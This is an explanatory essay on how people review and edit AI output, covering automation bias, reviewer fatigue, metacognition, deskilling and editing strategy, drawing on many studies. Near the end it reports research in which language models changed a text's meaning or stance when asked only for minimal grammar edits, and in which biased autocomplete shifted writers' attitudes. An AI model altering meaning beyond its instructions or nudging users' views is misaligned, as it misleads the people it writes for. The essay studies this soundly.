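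These experiments can't show how well people catch rare errors, because errors were so common in them. Qazi and colleagues put errors into three of six recommendations, as did a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the programming study, two of every three outputs participants received were defective. None of these studies compared a high error rate with a low one, so people might do much worse at work if errors are rarer there.

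The lung pathology trial is some evidence against the idea that reviewers miss errors mainly because errors are rare. The model was wrong in only 2.3 per cent of readings, so if rarity mattered most, the pathologists should have followed most of its errors. They made 12 harmful adoptions of wrong predictions out of a possible 120, or 10 per cent. But they were specialists looking at the tissue itself and could form a view without the model. The developers also counted harm by a strict definition, so 10 per cent may understate how often the pathologists went along with a mistake.

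Even if reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, fewer may get through. If half of 100 drafts are defective and a reviewer misses 40 per cent of those, 20 bad drafts get through. If a better model gets only 2 in 100 wrong, she could miss 80 per cent of the bad drafts and still let through fewer than two on average. Her readers are much better off, but her review now catches only one error in five, which matters to anyone relying on it as a safeguard.

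### Fatigue

Checking is tiring, and tired people may check badly. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim in *When Help Hurts*, giving 60 people three Python tasks and comparing three ways of using the same AI model (suggestions within the code, a chat and structured prompts) with working unaided. With AI, people finished faster, made fewer mistakes and reported a lower workload.

Their stress and fatigue still increased from task to task, and part of the increase was associated with what the researchers call verification load. They measured it from signs of checking and repair in the recordings, such as failed runs, rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. People may therefore find each task easier with AI and still be more tired after several of them. The experiment was a single session with a small follow-up the next day, so it can't show the effects of months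 of such work.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports a less favourable result. When people had to understand existing code, AI help increased their workload at every program size and experience level. The paper's explanation is that they had to compare the AI's account with their own as well as understand the code. The two experiments' results may differ because the tasks were different. An assistant that writes code takes over some of the work, but people who use one to explain code still have to read the original as well as the explanation.

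In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described mental strain from processing AI output and checking it repeatedly. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said review now drains them more and they have less patience for it. The study concludes that the extra burden leads to shallow reviews and unreviewed changes. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* mention another source of strain, having to reconstruct the purpose of code whose author may never have had one.

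These are people's own accounts, and none of the studies measured whether the same reviewer catches fewer errors when tired. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses in *Looks Fine to Me*, because participants did much better in the second round, when they had been working longer. Time pressure also had a limited effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Rushed pathologists switched to wrong advice no more often than others, at about 7 per cent of estimates, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth.

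Fatigue probably matters most in a long day of similar reviews, which the experiments did not include. Reviewers also can't easily avoid it by checking more efficiently, because some of the effort that tires them may also help them find errors. Fan and colleagues counted pauses as part of the load, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught defects spent more of their time not typing than those who missed them.

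### Rejecting good output

All these causes lead reviewers to accept too much, but reviewers also reject good output. In the dermatology study, doctors kept their own wrong answer 36 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and gave up their own right answer 35 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. The rates were similar, but because the AI was usually right, the first mistake was far more common, with 61 cases against 17.

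Good output can also go unused without anyone explicitly rejecting it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have dismissed the model's correct answers or not asked the questions that would have produced them.

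*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. They still did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

One possible reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Do as AI say* found no aversion among the doctors it tested. The findings may differ partly because of what people know about their own ability. An expert has more grounds for overruling a machine and does so more often, which protects against the machine's errors but also leads the expert to reject some of its correct answers.

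Suspicion alone is therefore a poor remedy. The dermatologists were most sceptical when no source seemed to support the AI, and they then resisted 92 per cent of its wrong answers but left two-thirds of its useful corrections unused. In the billing task, a suspicious reviewer who reruns the supplied example five times learns no more than a trusting one who runs it once. Either reviewer would learn more by testing a charge with an equal refund. A total other than zero is a reason to reject the code, and a total of zero after a fix is a reason to accept that part of it.

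## The skills that reviewing requires

To find the fault in the billing program, a reviewer has to know what a refund should do to a bill, suspect that the code handles refunds incorrectly, think of testing a charge with an equal refund, and recognise £40 as the wrong answer. These are separate skills, and a review can fail if the reviewer lacks any one of them.

Suppose a school cook asks a chatbot to turn a family lasagne recipe into one for 120 pupils. The chatbot multiplies the ingredients, moves the lasagne into deep catering trays, keeps the original baking time of 45 minutes and suggests a different pasta for pupils who can't eat gluten. The cook needs five skills to review the recipe:

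- *Domain knowledge* is knowing what right looks like. The cook knows that a deep tray takes longer to heat through than a family dish.
- *Anticipating failure* is guessing where this particular output could be wrong. She expects the quantities to be right, because they only need multiplying, but she suspects the baking time.
- *Designing a check* is finding a test that would come out differently if the suspicion were true. She bakes one tray and puts a thermometer in the middle. The edge heats up first, so a reading there could look fine either way.
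- *Interpreting the result* is working out what the check shows. If the middle is only at 50°C, she has to recognise that the lasagne is undercooked even though the top is brown, and rule out a faulty oven.
- *Metacognition* is awareness and control of one's own thinking. In a review, it mostly means knowing the limits of one's own judgement. The cook trusts herself on baking times but not on coeliac disease, so she asks a dietitian about the pasta.

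This is a practical breakdown, and the skills overlap. The other four draw on domain knowledge, but domain knowledge doesn't guarantee them. A cook with thirty years' experience won't test the baking time if she doesn't realize the chatbot left it unchanged. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, proficient programmers repaired more silent defects than beginners did, yet most of the failed reviews never tested a specific requirement.

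### Knowing how far to trust one's own judgement

Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues were among the first to analyse the last of these skills in detail, in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023). They compare a person using generative AI with a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to be clear about the goal, divide it into tasks she can explain, decide what to delegate, and judge the work that comes back. These tasks require monitoring, such as noticing that she hasn't understood a paragraph, and control, such as deciding to reread it.

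Judging an output mainly demands well-placed confidence. People's confidence can mislead them in two ways. It can have poor *calibration*, meaning that it doesn't match how often they are right, or poor *resolution*, meaning that it doesn't separate their right judgements from their wrong ones.

Two reviewers might each judge 100 claims and get 80 right. The first is 80 per cent sure of every judgement, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use her confidence to find her 20 mistakes. The second is sure of 70 judgements and unsure of 30, and 18 of his 20 mistakes are among those 30, so he could correct almost all his mistakes by rechecking only the judgements he is unsure of. A reviewer with good calibration can judge whether she needs help with a whole piece of work, but she needs good resolution to know which parts to recheck.

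Tankelevitch and colleagues give several reasons why generative AI makes well-adjusted confidence hard to achieve:

- The output arrives quickly. In earlier experiments, people judged answers to problems as more correct when the answers appeared sooner. Speed and fluency may also make reviewers more confident in their own ability to judge the output.
- The output can be long. In reasoning experiments, people settled for less certainty the longer a problem took, even when they could answer "I don't know". A reviewer on page 20 of a report may likewise accept a doubt that she would have followed up on page one.
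- A bad output has several possible causes. The request may have been vague, the model may be poor at the task, or the same request might have produced a better answer on another try. A reviewer who can't tell these apart doesn't know whether to doubt her instructions or the model.
- Many outputs have no objective score. Someone who never learns which of her emails went down badly can't adjust her confidence in judging emails.

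Most of the early evidence came from research on memory, reasoning and older AI systems that gave recommendations. In one chess study, people's confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. In a study of logical reasoning, poor performers overestimated themselves and relied on the AI too little. Misplaced self-confidence can therefore lead people to reject good output as well as approve bad output.

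### Equally sure when right and when wrong

A later experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), measured how accurately 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model, and how confident they were. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, in this case of a function's result. Some researchers hope that programmers will be able to review a few assertions instead of a whole program. Participants saw short functions, each with an assertion. They could assume that the function was right, and had to say whether the assertion described it correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

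The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Random guessing would have caught about as many of the incorrect assertions, but it would also have rejected half of the correct ones, whereas the programmers rejected only 26 per cent. They could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, but leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so it gave almost no indication of which judgements were right.

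One function returned the items that two lists have in common, listing each item once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would have accepted only 1, 1. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error, though 92 per cent of those who saw the correct assertion approved it. The error is hard to see by reading, but trying a list with a repeated number exposes it. For another function, most people caught the incorrect assertion, but only 18 per cent recognised the correct one.

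People who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people did worse than with a complete comment and were more confident than with no comment.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they made 50 such judgements. Some compared the assertion with the function's description one requirement at a time, which worked well when a requirement was plainly missing. Others traced the logic or tried examples. People relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases, which accounted for seven of the 11 wrong answers.

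Participants used a counterexample, a case that would make the assertion fail, in 18 of the 29 instances where they judged an assertion to be wrong. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a judgement they had already formed. Using counterexamples this way doesn't help reviewers find errors they don't already suspect. One participant did try to break an assertion that "seems right", and reviewers would probably catch more errors if they did this routinely.

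Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Most participants already had at least moderate Python skills, which would make a difference harder to detect. Reading a compact logical statement may also take a skill that everyday programming doesn't develop. The assertions came from older models and covered only short functions. The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during the analysis, so that result needs to be replicated.

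### Where the effort of thinking goes

Confidence may also affect whether people examine an output at all. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said, for each one, whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether AI had made various kinds of thinking more or less effortful. They reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the examples.

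Participants rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. Each extra point was associated with half the odds of critical thinking. If three in four people thought critically at one level of confidence, about three in five would do so one point higher. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's work with about 36 per cent higher odds. General trust in AI had no clear link to critical thinking once the analysis accounted for confidence in the particular task.

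In most examples, people said that AI had reduced the effort of thinking. They reported less effort in 55 per cent of examples involving evaluation, the lowest share for any type of thinking, and in 79 per cent of those involving understanding and organising information. Lee and colleagues describe three shifts in where people put their remaining effort.

The first shift was from gathering information to verifying it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said that it tended to make things up to support whatever point he was arguing, so he had to spend time checking its answers.

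Effort also moved from solving a problem to integrating the AI's response, which means choosing the useful parts and fitting them to the rest of the work. One person found that adapting generated code to existing code took more effort than writing it from scratch. Integrating a response requires knowledge of the particular workplace, which a general course in critical thinking can't supply.

Finally, people moved from carrying out a task to what the researchers call *stewardship*. A steward tells the AI what they want, steers it, judges whether the result is good enough and remains accountable for it. A participant who used Copilot to study a subject in depth had to repeatedly bring it back to the right line of thought, because small inconsistencies grew during the conversation. Stewardship relies heavily on metacognition, since the person has to remember the goal while the AI keeps producing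 something slightly different.

### What stops people from thinking critically

Lee and colleagues sort the obstacles that people described into three groups. One group is barriers of awareness, where a person sees no need to think critically. Some participants considered the task trivial, and others had found the AI reliable before. A few doubted their own grammar or legal writing so much that they accepted the AI's version by default.

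A person who faces a motivation barrier may see the need to review but have little reason to do it. A sales worker with a daily quota said there was no time to ponder the results. A woman who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of her team. This division of labour is sensible if her colleagues do check the content, but it is dangerous if they assume she already has.

A barrier of ability stops people who want to examine or improve the output from doing so. Some didn't know the subject well enough to spot a mistake. Others could see that an output was poor but didn't know how to fix it. One was a woman whose colleagues criticised a document that ChatGPT had helped her write.

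Each barrier needs a different remedy. Training may help someone who can't judge a legal letter, but it won't give the sales worker more time.

The survey has serious limits as evidence about reviewing. It recorded what people remembered and chose to report, and some participants confused using less effort overall with thinking less critically. Someone who accepts a draft unchanged may have thought hard about it first. About 72 per cent of participants were under 35, and all used AI regularly.

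The links with confidence are also only correlations. Confidence in the AI may lead people to think less, but people who rarely check also rarely find errors, which would keep them confident. Or the AI may have been good at the tasks where people trusted it, in which case lighter scrutiny was reasonable. Self-confidence is not the same as skill, either. The programmers judging assertions were confident and often wrong, so an employer who only makes staff feel more confident shouldn't expect better reviews.

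### Willingness to check and ability to judge

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) present a 13-item questionnaire that measures how inclined people are to think critically about AI. They developed and tested it in six studies with 1,341 participants. The questionnaire covers verification, motivation and reflection. Verification is the tendency to check the content and sources of what an AI produces. Motivation is the willingness to learn how AI models work and where they fail. Reflection is thinking about the wider consequences of relying on AI.

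In the final study, people who scored higher on the questionnaire used more varied ways of checking and used them more often. They also judged more accurately whether a chatbot's statements were true, and reflected more deeply on the responsible use of AI. The accuracy result is the most useful because it relates questionnaire scores to performance on a task. It doesn't show that raising someone's score would make them more accurate, since people who like to check things may also know more. The questionnaire measures how inclined people are to check, so someone can score high and still choose an ineffective way of checking.

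A survey of students suggests that people can have the habit of checking AI output without the ability to judge it. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, analysed questionnaires from 313 university students and interviewed 18. Although 91.6 per cent said they verified AI output, 74.4 per cent said they had become better at evaluating its accuracy, fewer than the 89.1 per cent who said they had become more efficient.

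One of the first two figures measures a present habit and the other measures change since the student began using AI, so a student who was always good at spotting errors could accurately report no improvement. The comparison with efficiency is fairer because both figures measure change. All the answers still depend on students' memories of their own progress, and some interviewees credited improvements in the AI.

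The interviews show more clearly how checking can fall short. One student asked the AI for a link to each paper and checked that the paper existed, which doesn't establish that the paper supports the claim. Another treated agreement between AI responses as a form of verification. A third, who was unfamiliar with tax law, accepted a wrong answer about it and concluded that people need to understand a field before they can judge AI answers about it.

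A fourth student admitted, "my judgment is not yet that strong", but looked up data and citations in authoritative sources. That student may be a safer reviewer than a more confident one. Recognising a weakness helps if it leads the reviewer to find better evidence or ask someone who knows more.

### Does reviewing preserve the skills it needs?

Bainbridge feared that operators who only monitor a machine would lose the skills they need to correct it. Reviewing AI output gives people some practice, but it may not be enough. A cook who only reads a chatbot's recipes has fewer chances to learn how food cooks in a deep tray.

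The evidence for such losses comes mostly from education. Kewenig and colleagues summarise large field studies in which AI tended to improve students' performance while they could use it but impair their performance once they couldn't, as in closed-book exams. Fan and Liu describe an experiment in which school pupils did better at maths practice with a standard chatbot but worse in a later exam without it. A version with safeguards for learning reduced the harm but gave no clear advantage in the exam. In another experiment, with 117 university students, those who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than the others but didn't clearly learn more.

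There are signs of the same problem in workplaces. Kewenig and colleagues cite research that found clinicians had become worse at detecting disease, and a study of a high-stakes workplace where early gains hid a decline in expert judgement that became apparent only later. An organisation could miss such a decline for a long time, because the finished work stays good as long as the AI performs well.

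Other studies suggest that the loss depends on how people use AI. Among programmers and students, those who handed whole tasks to AI lost conceptual understanding, while some who used it to support their own work kept learning. In an experiment with cover letters, people who practised with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples put in less effort, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors.

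When people start using AI also seems to matter. Students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model gained most on a later task done without one. In a study of knowledge work, people who had enough time and didn't use AI at the start thought more critically and remembered more of the material. A reviewer who sketches an answer before reading the AI's version may therefore keep more of the knowledge that reviewing requires. One student interviewed by Fan and Liu thought a problem through first, then asked the AI for guided steps instead of the answer.

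Kewenig and colleagues caution that it is too early for a general verdict, because journals tend to favour striking results (publication bias) and the studies' methods differ widely. One comparison of courses at a large American university found that ChatGPT's arrival had no significant effect on grades. Most of these studies also tested whether people could do the work themselves, so they are evidence about domain knowledge but only weak evidence about whether people become worse at finding errors in AI output.

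Metacognition might also suffer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links routine outsourcing to AI with small to moderate declines in people's awareness of their own thinking and in the accuracy of their judgements. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, found no clear effect of this kind. Participants predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 of a question, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. AI also made no clear difference to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiment could still have missed a small effect.

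Lee and colleagues see a risk in thinking critically only when the stakes are high, because people then get little regular practice. This complicates the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile. A check that fails the rule may still be worth doing occasionally if it keeps the reviewer able to handle high-stakes cases. Nobody has yet worked out how often reviewers should do such checks.

### What training improves

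People can learn to judge their own thinking better. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite studies in which feedback on people's judgements of their own performance made those judgements more accurate. Other kinds of metacognitive support helped children and adults with tasks such as understanding lectures and mathematical reasoning. This research did not involve reviewing generative AI output, and psychologists still debate how far metacognitive skill in one subject carries over to another.

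An experiment by Kewenig and colleagues found that people can learn to direct AI better. They had 297 workers write two short briefs with an AI assistant. During the first task, one group had on-screen controls that prompted them to specify their goals and break down the work. This group wrote better briefs in both tasks, even though the controls were gone in the second. They had learned to give the AI clearer goals and a better breakdown of the task. There was some evidence that they also remembered more about the topics three days later.

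Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding than the other group did. An employer who chose training by how easy or helpful it felt might reject something that worked. The second task was in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting change in skill. The experiment also trained people in planning and didn't test whether they got better at finding errors.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback about people's own thinking reduced how much of it they handed over to an AI assistant. The feedback did not clearly improve their predictions of their own scores or how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

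The evidence on catching errors is even weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers did better after feedback, but practice alone could explain the gain. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, all the doctors had completed AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped them resist bad advice.

Students don't seem to think judging AI output is the skill they most lack. When Fan and Liu asked how universities could help, 83 students gave usable comments. Of these, 41 asked for practical instruction in using AI and only nine asked for help evaluating what it produces.

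A more targeted exercise would give people outputs with known errors, ask them to write down what they tested and how sure they were, and then show them the errors. For the billing program, a reviewer who never thought of refunds needs practice anticipating failures, while one who tested a refund and accepted £40 needs practice interpreting results. A reviewer who was equally sure of every answer, right or wrong, learns not to rely on confidence to decide when to stop checking.

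## Editing a draft

A reviewer who has found a fault still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the manager of a bus depot wants a notice for the staff board about Alan Price, a mechanic who is retiring. She gives a chatbot his name, his last day and the place of his leaving party, and it produces this (an invented example):

> **Celebrating Alan Price! Canteen, 4 pm**
>
> For over three decades, Alan Price has been the beating heart of our depot, a steady presence in an ever-changing world. His dedication seemed to inspire everyone around him, and his legacy will echo through these halls for generations. Alan retires on Friday 20 March. Please join us in the canteen at 4 pm to celebrate his remarkable journey.

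She can pin it up as it is, edit it, ask for another draft with better instructions, or write the notice herself.

### Accept, edit, regenerate or start afresh

| Choice | Signs that favour it |
|---|---|
| Accept | The draft has passed the checks that the stakes call for, and any further changes would be a matter of taste |
| Edit | The purpose and structure are right, and the reviewer can point to each fault and knows what should replace it |
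| Regenerate | One missing fact or misunderstood aim explains most of the faults, and the reviewer can state it in a sentence or two |
| Start afresh | The model lacks most of what the piece needs, or the reviewer can't tell which parts to trust |

Regenerating a draft takes little typing, but the new draft may contain new errors. A reviewer who has already checked nine figures can keep most of that work by editing, but would have to check all nine again after regenerating. The best time to decide whether to regenerate is therefore after a quick first read, before verifying anything.

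Better instructions don't fix every fault. In a follow-up to their experiment on political writing, Röttger and colleagues told the AI model to preserve the writer's stance. Its paragraphs still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.4 points without the instruction. That difference could be due to chance. If a second draft has the same fault as the first, a third will probably have it too, so the reviewer should correct it by hand.

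The useful comparison is between the time it would take to repair the draft and the time it would take to write a new one. Discarding a complete draft can feel wasteful, but this one took only seconds to make. The depot manager's choice is a close one because the notice is short and she knows Alan, whereas the model had only his name.

### The order of work

If she decides to edit, she can work from the largest faults to the smallest:

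1. *Purpose and structure.* Decide what readers should know or do after reading, then cut, move or add whole passages.
2. *Claims.* Verify and correct what is left.
3. *Wording.* Improve the sentences that have survived.
4. *The changed text.* Reread every change with the sentences around it, and look for other places that mention the same thing.

An editor who starts with the wording will polish sentences that are later cut. If she spends five minutes on each of eight paragraphs and then cuts three, she has wasted 15 minutes. She may also hesitate to cut a paragraph she has just improved.

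Early polishing can also hide deeper faults. "His dedication seemed to inspire everyone" is vague because the model had no information about what Alan had done. Changing it to "His dedication inspired everyone" improves the sentence but adds nothing about Alan, and it removes the weak phrasing that might have alerted the editor to the gap.

The last reading matters even more when a model makes the corrections. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes research in which models changed the meaning of texts even when asked to make "minimal edits" or correct only the grammar. The revised texts were more formal and impersonal, with far fewer first-person expressions. A writer who asks a chatbot to fix the commas should compare the old and new versions side by side, because the new one may read well even if its meaning has changed.

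### The notice after editing

The depot manager's edited version reads:

> **Alan Price's leaving party: canteen, 2 pm**
>
> Alan Price retires on Friday 20 March after 28 years in our workshop. Please join us in the canteen at 2 pm, between shifts, to say goodbye. In the snow of December 2010 he slept at the depot for three nights so that the first buses would start.

| Stage | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
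| Structure | Moved the date and the party to the top | Drivers read the board on the way to their buses and may stop after two sentences |
| Claims | Changed "over three decades" to "28 years" | The model guessed, and his personnel file shows that he started in 1998 |
| Claims | Changed 4 pm to 2 pm | The model guessed this too, and most drivers are on the road at four |
| Wording | Replaced the sentence about dedication with the nights in the snow | It could describe anyone, but people at the depot remember the snow |
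| Wording | Cut "beating heart" and "ever-changing world" | Both are clichés |
| Wording | Cut the legacy echoing through the halls | It is too grand for a bus depot |
| Wording | Changed "celebrate his remarkable journey" to "say goodbye" | Her staff talk like this |
| Last reading | Changed the time in the heading | It still said 4 pm |

Most of the draft's words have gone, so she might have finished sooner by writing the notice herself.

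### What professional writers change

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) examines how trained writers edit AI prose. The researchers used three models from 2024 to generate 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words, mostly literary fiction, with some travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. The prompts asked the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits and assigned each to one of seven categories. The categories came from an earlier stage, in which eight writers had described the faults in their own words.

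| Category | What the writers objected to | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Inelegant or ill-fitting words, such as "seemed to amplify" instead of "amplified" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | Repeating or explaining what readers can work out | 18% |
| Cliché | Overused phrases and comparisons | 17% |
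| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | Showy language, generalities, and shifts between past and present | 17% together |

About three-quarters of the edits replaced text, 18 per cent mainly deleted it and only 8 per cent mainly added to it. Editors of factual work may need to add more, because an article about a real party, for example, can't leave out the date. The study therefore provides good evidence about editing wording but little about correcting claims.

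The writers also rated each paragraph's original quality from 1 to 10. They made an average of 10.2 edits to each paragraph rated 2 and 2.4 to each rated 10. Higher-rated paragraphs needed fewer corrections for cliché and awkward phrasing, but roughly as many for unnecessary exposition and lack of detail. An editor who judges a draft by how well its sentences read could easily miss the last two faults.

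Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing how the versions differed. The first was the unedited original, and the second had been edited by a human writer. In the third, the model that wrote the paragraph had rewritten its weak passages, guided by examples of the writers' edits. Three people ranked each set, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. The human edit had an average rank of 1.5, the model's edit 2.0 and the original 2.5. The human edit came first in 65 per cent of the rankings.

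The model had to find the weak passages itself in half of the paragraphs, and in the other half the researchers showed it the passages a human writer had marked. Its edits ranked equally well either way, which suggests that it had more trouble rewriting weak passages than finding them. It was good at simplifying ornate language and mostly poor at adding specific detail. An editor can therefore reasonably ask a model to make a passage plainer, but should supply the details herself.

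The judges belonged to the same small group as the editors, so they may have shared tastes that ordinary readers don't have. They also agreed only moderately with one another. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The writers sometimes marked the same phrase for different reasons, and sometimes one rewrote a phrase that another left alone. Current models may have different habits, so a list of suspect phrases from 2024 will be less useful than the categories.

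### Measuring how much an editor changes

Baumler, Bao and colleagues note in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) that research on machine translation has long treated post-editing as a way to improve both quality and speed. Translators often agree in advance how far the editing should go. *Light post-editing* makes a text accurate and understandable but leaves clumsy style alone. *Full post-editing* aims for a text as good as a human translation. Light post-editing is enough for a company that wants to understand a foreign customer's complaint, but its sales brochure needs full post-editing. Agreeing in advance how much to edit would also help office workers, who can otherwise spend an hour improving the style of a note that two people will read.

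Translators also separate the effort of an edit into time, keystrokes and thinking. Someone can consider a sentence for two minutes and then change one letter, so counting keystrokes can badly understate the work.

Similarly, in the writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people with an AI assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions appeared only when people paused, and were on screen for about 110 seconds in total. The researchers estimated that, given how long people without AI paused, suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. People with the assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

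The *edit rate* measures how much of a draft an editor changed. It is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text. An edit usually means inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a phrase. Six edits in a corrected text of 40 words give a rate of 0.15.

An important correction can produce a low rate. Suppose a translated leaflet tells patients to take their tablets with milk, when the original tells them not to. Inserting "not" into a 40-word text gives a rate of 1 / 40, or 0.025. Twenty changes of style in a text of the same length give a rate of 0.5, 20 times as high, though they may make no difference to patients. The rate also depends on the editor, as the three writers with the same 50 paragraphs showed.

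An edit rate of zero is the hardest to interpret, because the editor may have read the draft carefully and found nothing to change, or may never have read it. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in a method for choosing which AI responses to send to an editor. The method counts a response as confirmed only if an editor has inspected it and left it unchanged, and treats the result as unknown if nobody inspected it. A company that counts every unedited draft as a success will overestimate how well its AI system performs, especially where staff do the least review.

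### How a draft anchors its editor

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. An editor who changes a draft until it seems acceptable will usually end up closer to it than if she had written from scratch. In the political writing experiment, most people didn't edit the AI paragraph. Among those who did, the median similarity between the original and edited versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical.

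One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed called the suggestions "more like a default". Many edits changed the style, such as replacing "however" with "but", and kept the underlying idea. One participant accepted a sentence claiming that social media was good for society overall, then deleted "overall" because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edited claim was less sweeping but still favoured social media, and he then supported it with his own experience.

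Suggestions sometimes influenced people who rejected them. Two participants disliked suggestions so much that they wrote arguments against them, which meant writing about topics the assistant had picked. Across all sessions, each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished post, nearly two of which the writer had typed. As with the odds reported earlier, part of this association may arise because writing about a topic leads to more suggestions on it.

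Anchoring is harmless if the draft is roughly right. A translator can check a draft against the original text, which limits how far it can mislead her. Someone editing an opinion piece can check the draft only against her own view, which she may not have worked out before reading it.

### Whether co-writing changes opinions

A model can change the opinion a text expresses, the opinion its writer holds, or both. The evidence on writers' own opinions comes mainly from studies of assistants that researchers deliberately biased. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who used the assistant had moved towards its position. The issues included standardised tests in education, the death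 penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that few people realise that chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way.

Writers' attitudes may shift partly because they elaborate on the assistant's suggestions. People tend to be more persuaded by arguments they have produced or developed themselves. Bhat and colleagues think writers may persuade themselves of a view by adding their own examples to the assistant's claims, but they had not tested this explanation. A survey taken straight after writing also can't show whether the new attitude lasts.

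Ordinary AI systems can change what a text argues even though they have no instruction to favour a side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of AI moved essays from taking a side towards a neutral position, and puts the change at 70 per cent. Röttger and colleagues found instead that AI made writers' opinions seem more extreme.

These results may differ because the models had different information about the writer's opinion. In the political experiment, the model started from the writer's stated opinion, so it could argue firmly for that view. A model that writes most of an essay with less guidance may hedge instead. If so, an editor should check whether a draft made from a vague request leaves out the writer's convictions, and whether a draft made from a clear opinion exaggerates them.

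Some of these changes help the writer. In two further experiments by Röttger and colleagues, readers trusted writers more when they read the writers' AI-assisted paragraphs, and found AI paragraphs slightly more persuasive than human ones. Someone contesting a parking fine might be happy to sound more confident than she is. Most writers in the main experiment welcomed help with clarity, but that help tended to come with the exaggeration they had objected to. When the researchers selected AI paragraphs that distorted the writer's stance less, the exaggeration fell by more than half. However, those paragraphs also improved clarity less, and the share of writers who preferred them to their own fell from 59 to 49 per cent.

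### Whether texts become more alike

Several experiments have found that people who get the same kind of AI help with their writing produce more similar work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone or with one of two language models. Essays written with the model tuned on human feedback were more alike in both vocabulary and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another.

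Röttger and colleagues suggest how writing can become more alike without anyone copying anyone else. AI made the biggest difference to the weakest writing. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded among the least confident gained about 18 points for confidence with AI, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three. The group's scores therefore moved closer together, at the confident end of the scale.

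AI editing can reduce the variety in people's writing even when they write the first draft themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared people's revisions of their own essays with three AI models' edits of the same essays. People made small changes of meaning in many different directions, while all three models made larger changes in the same direction. Switching to another model may therefore not restore the variety.

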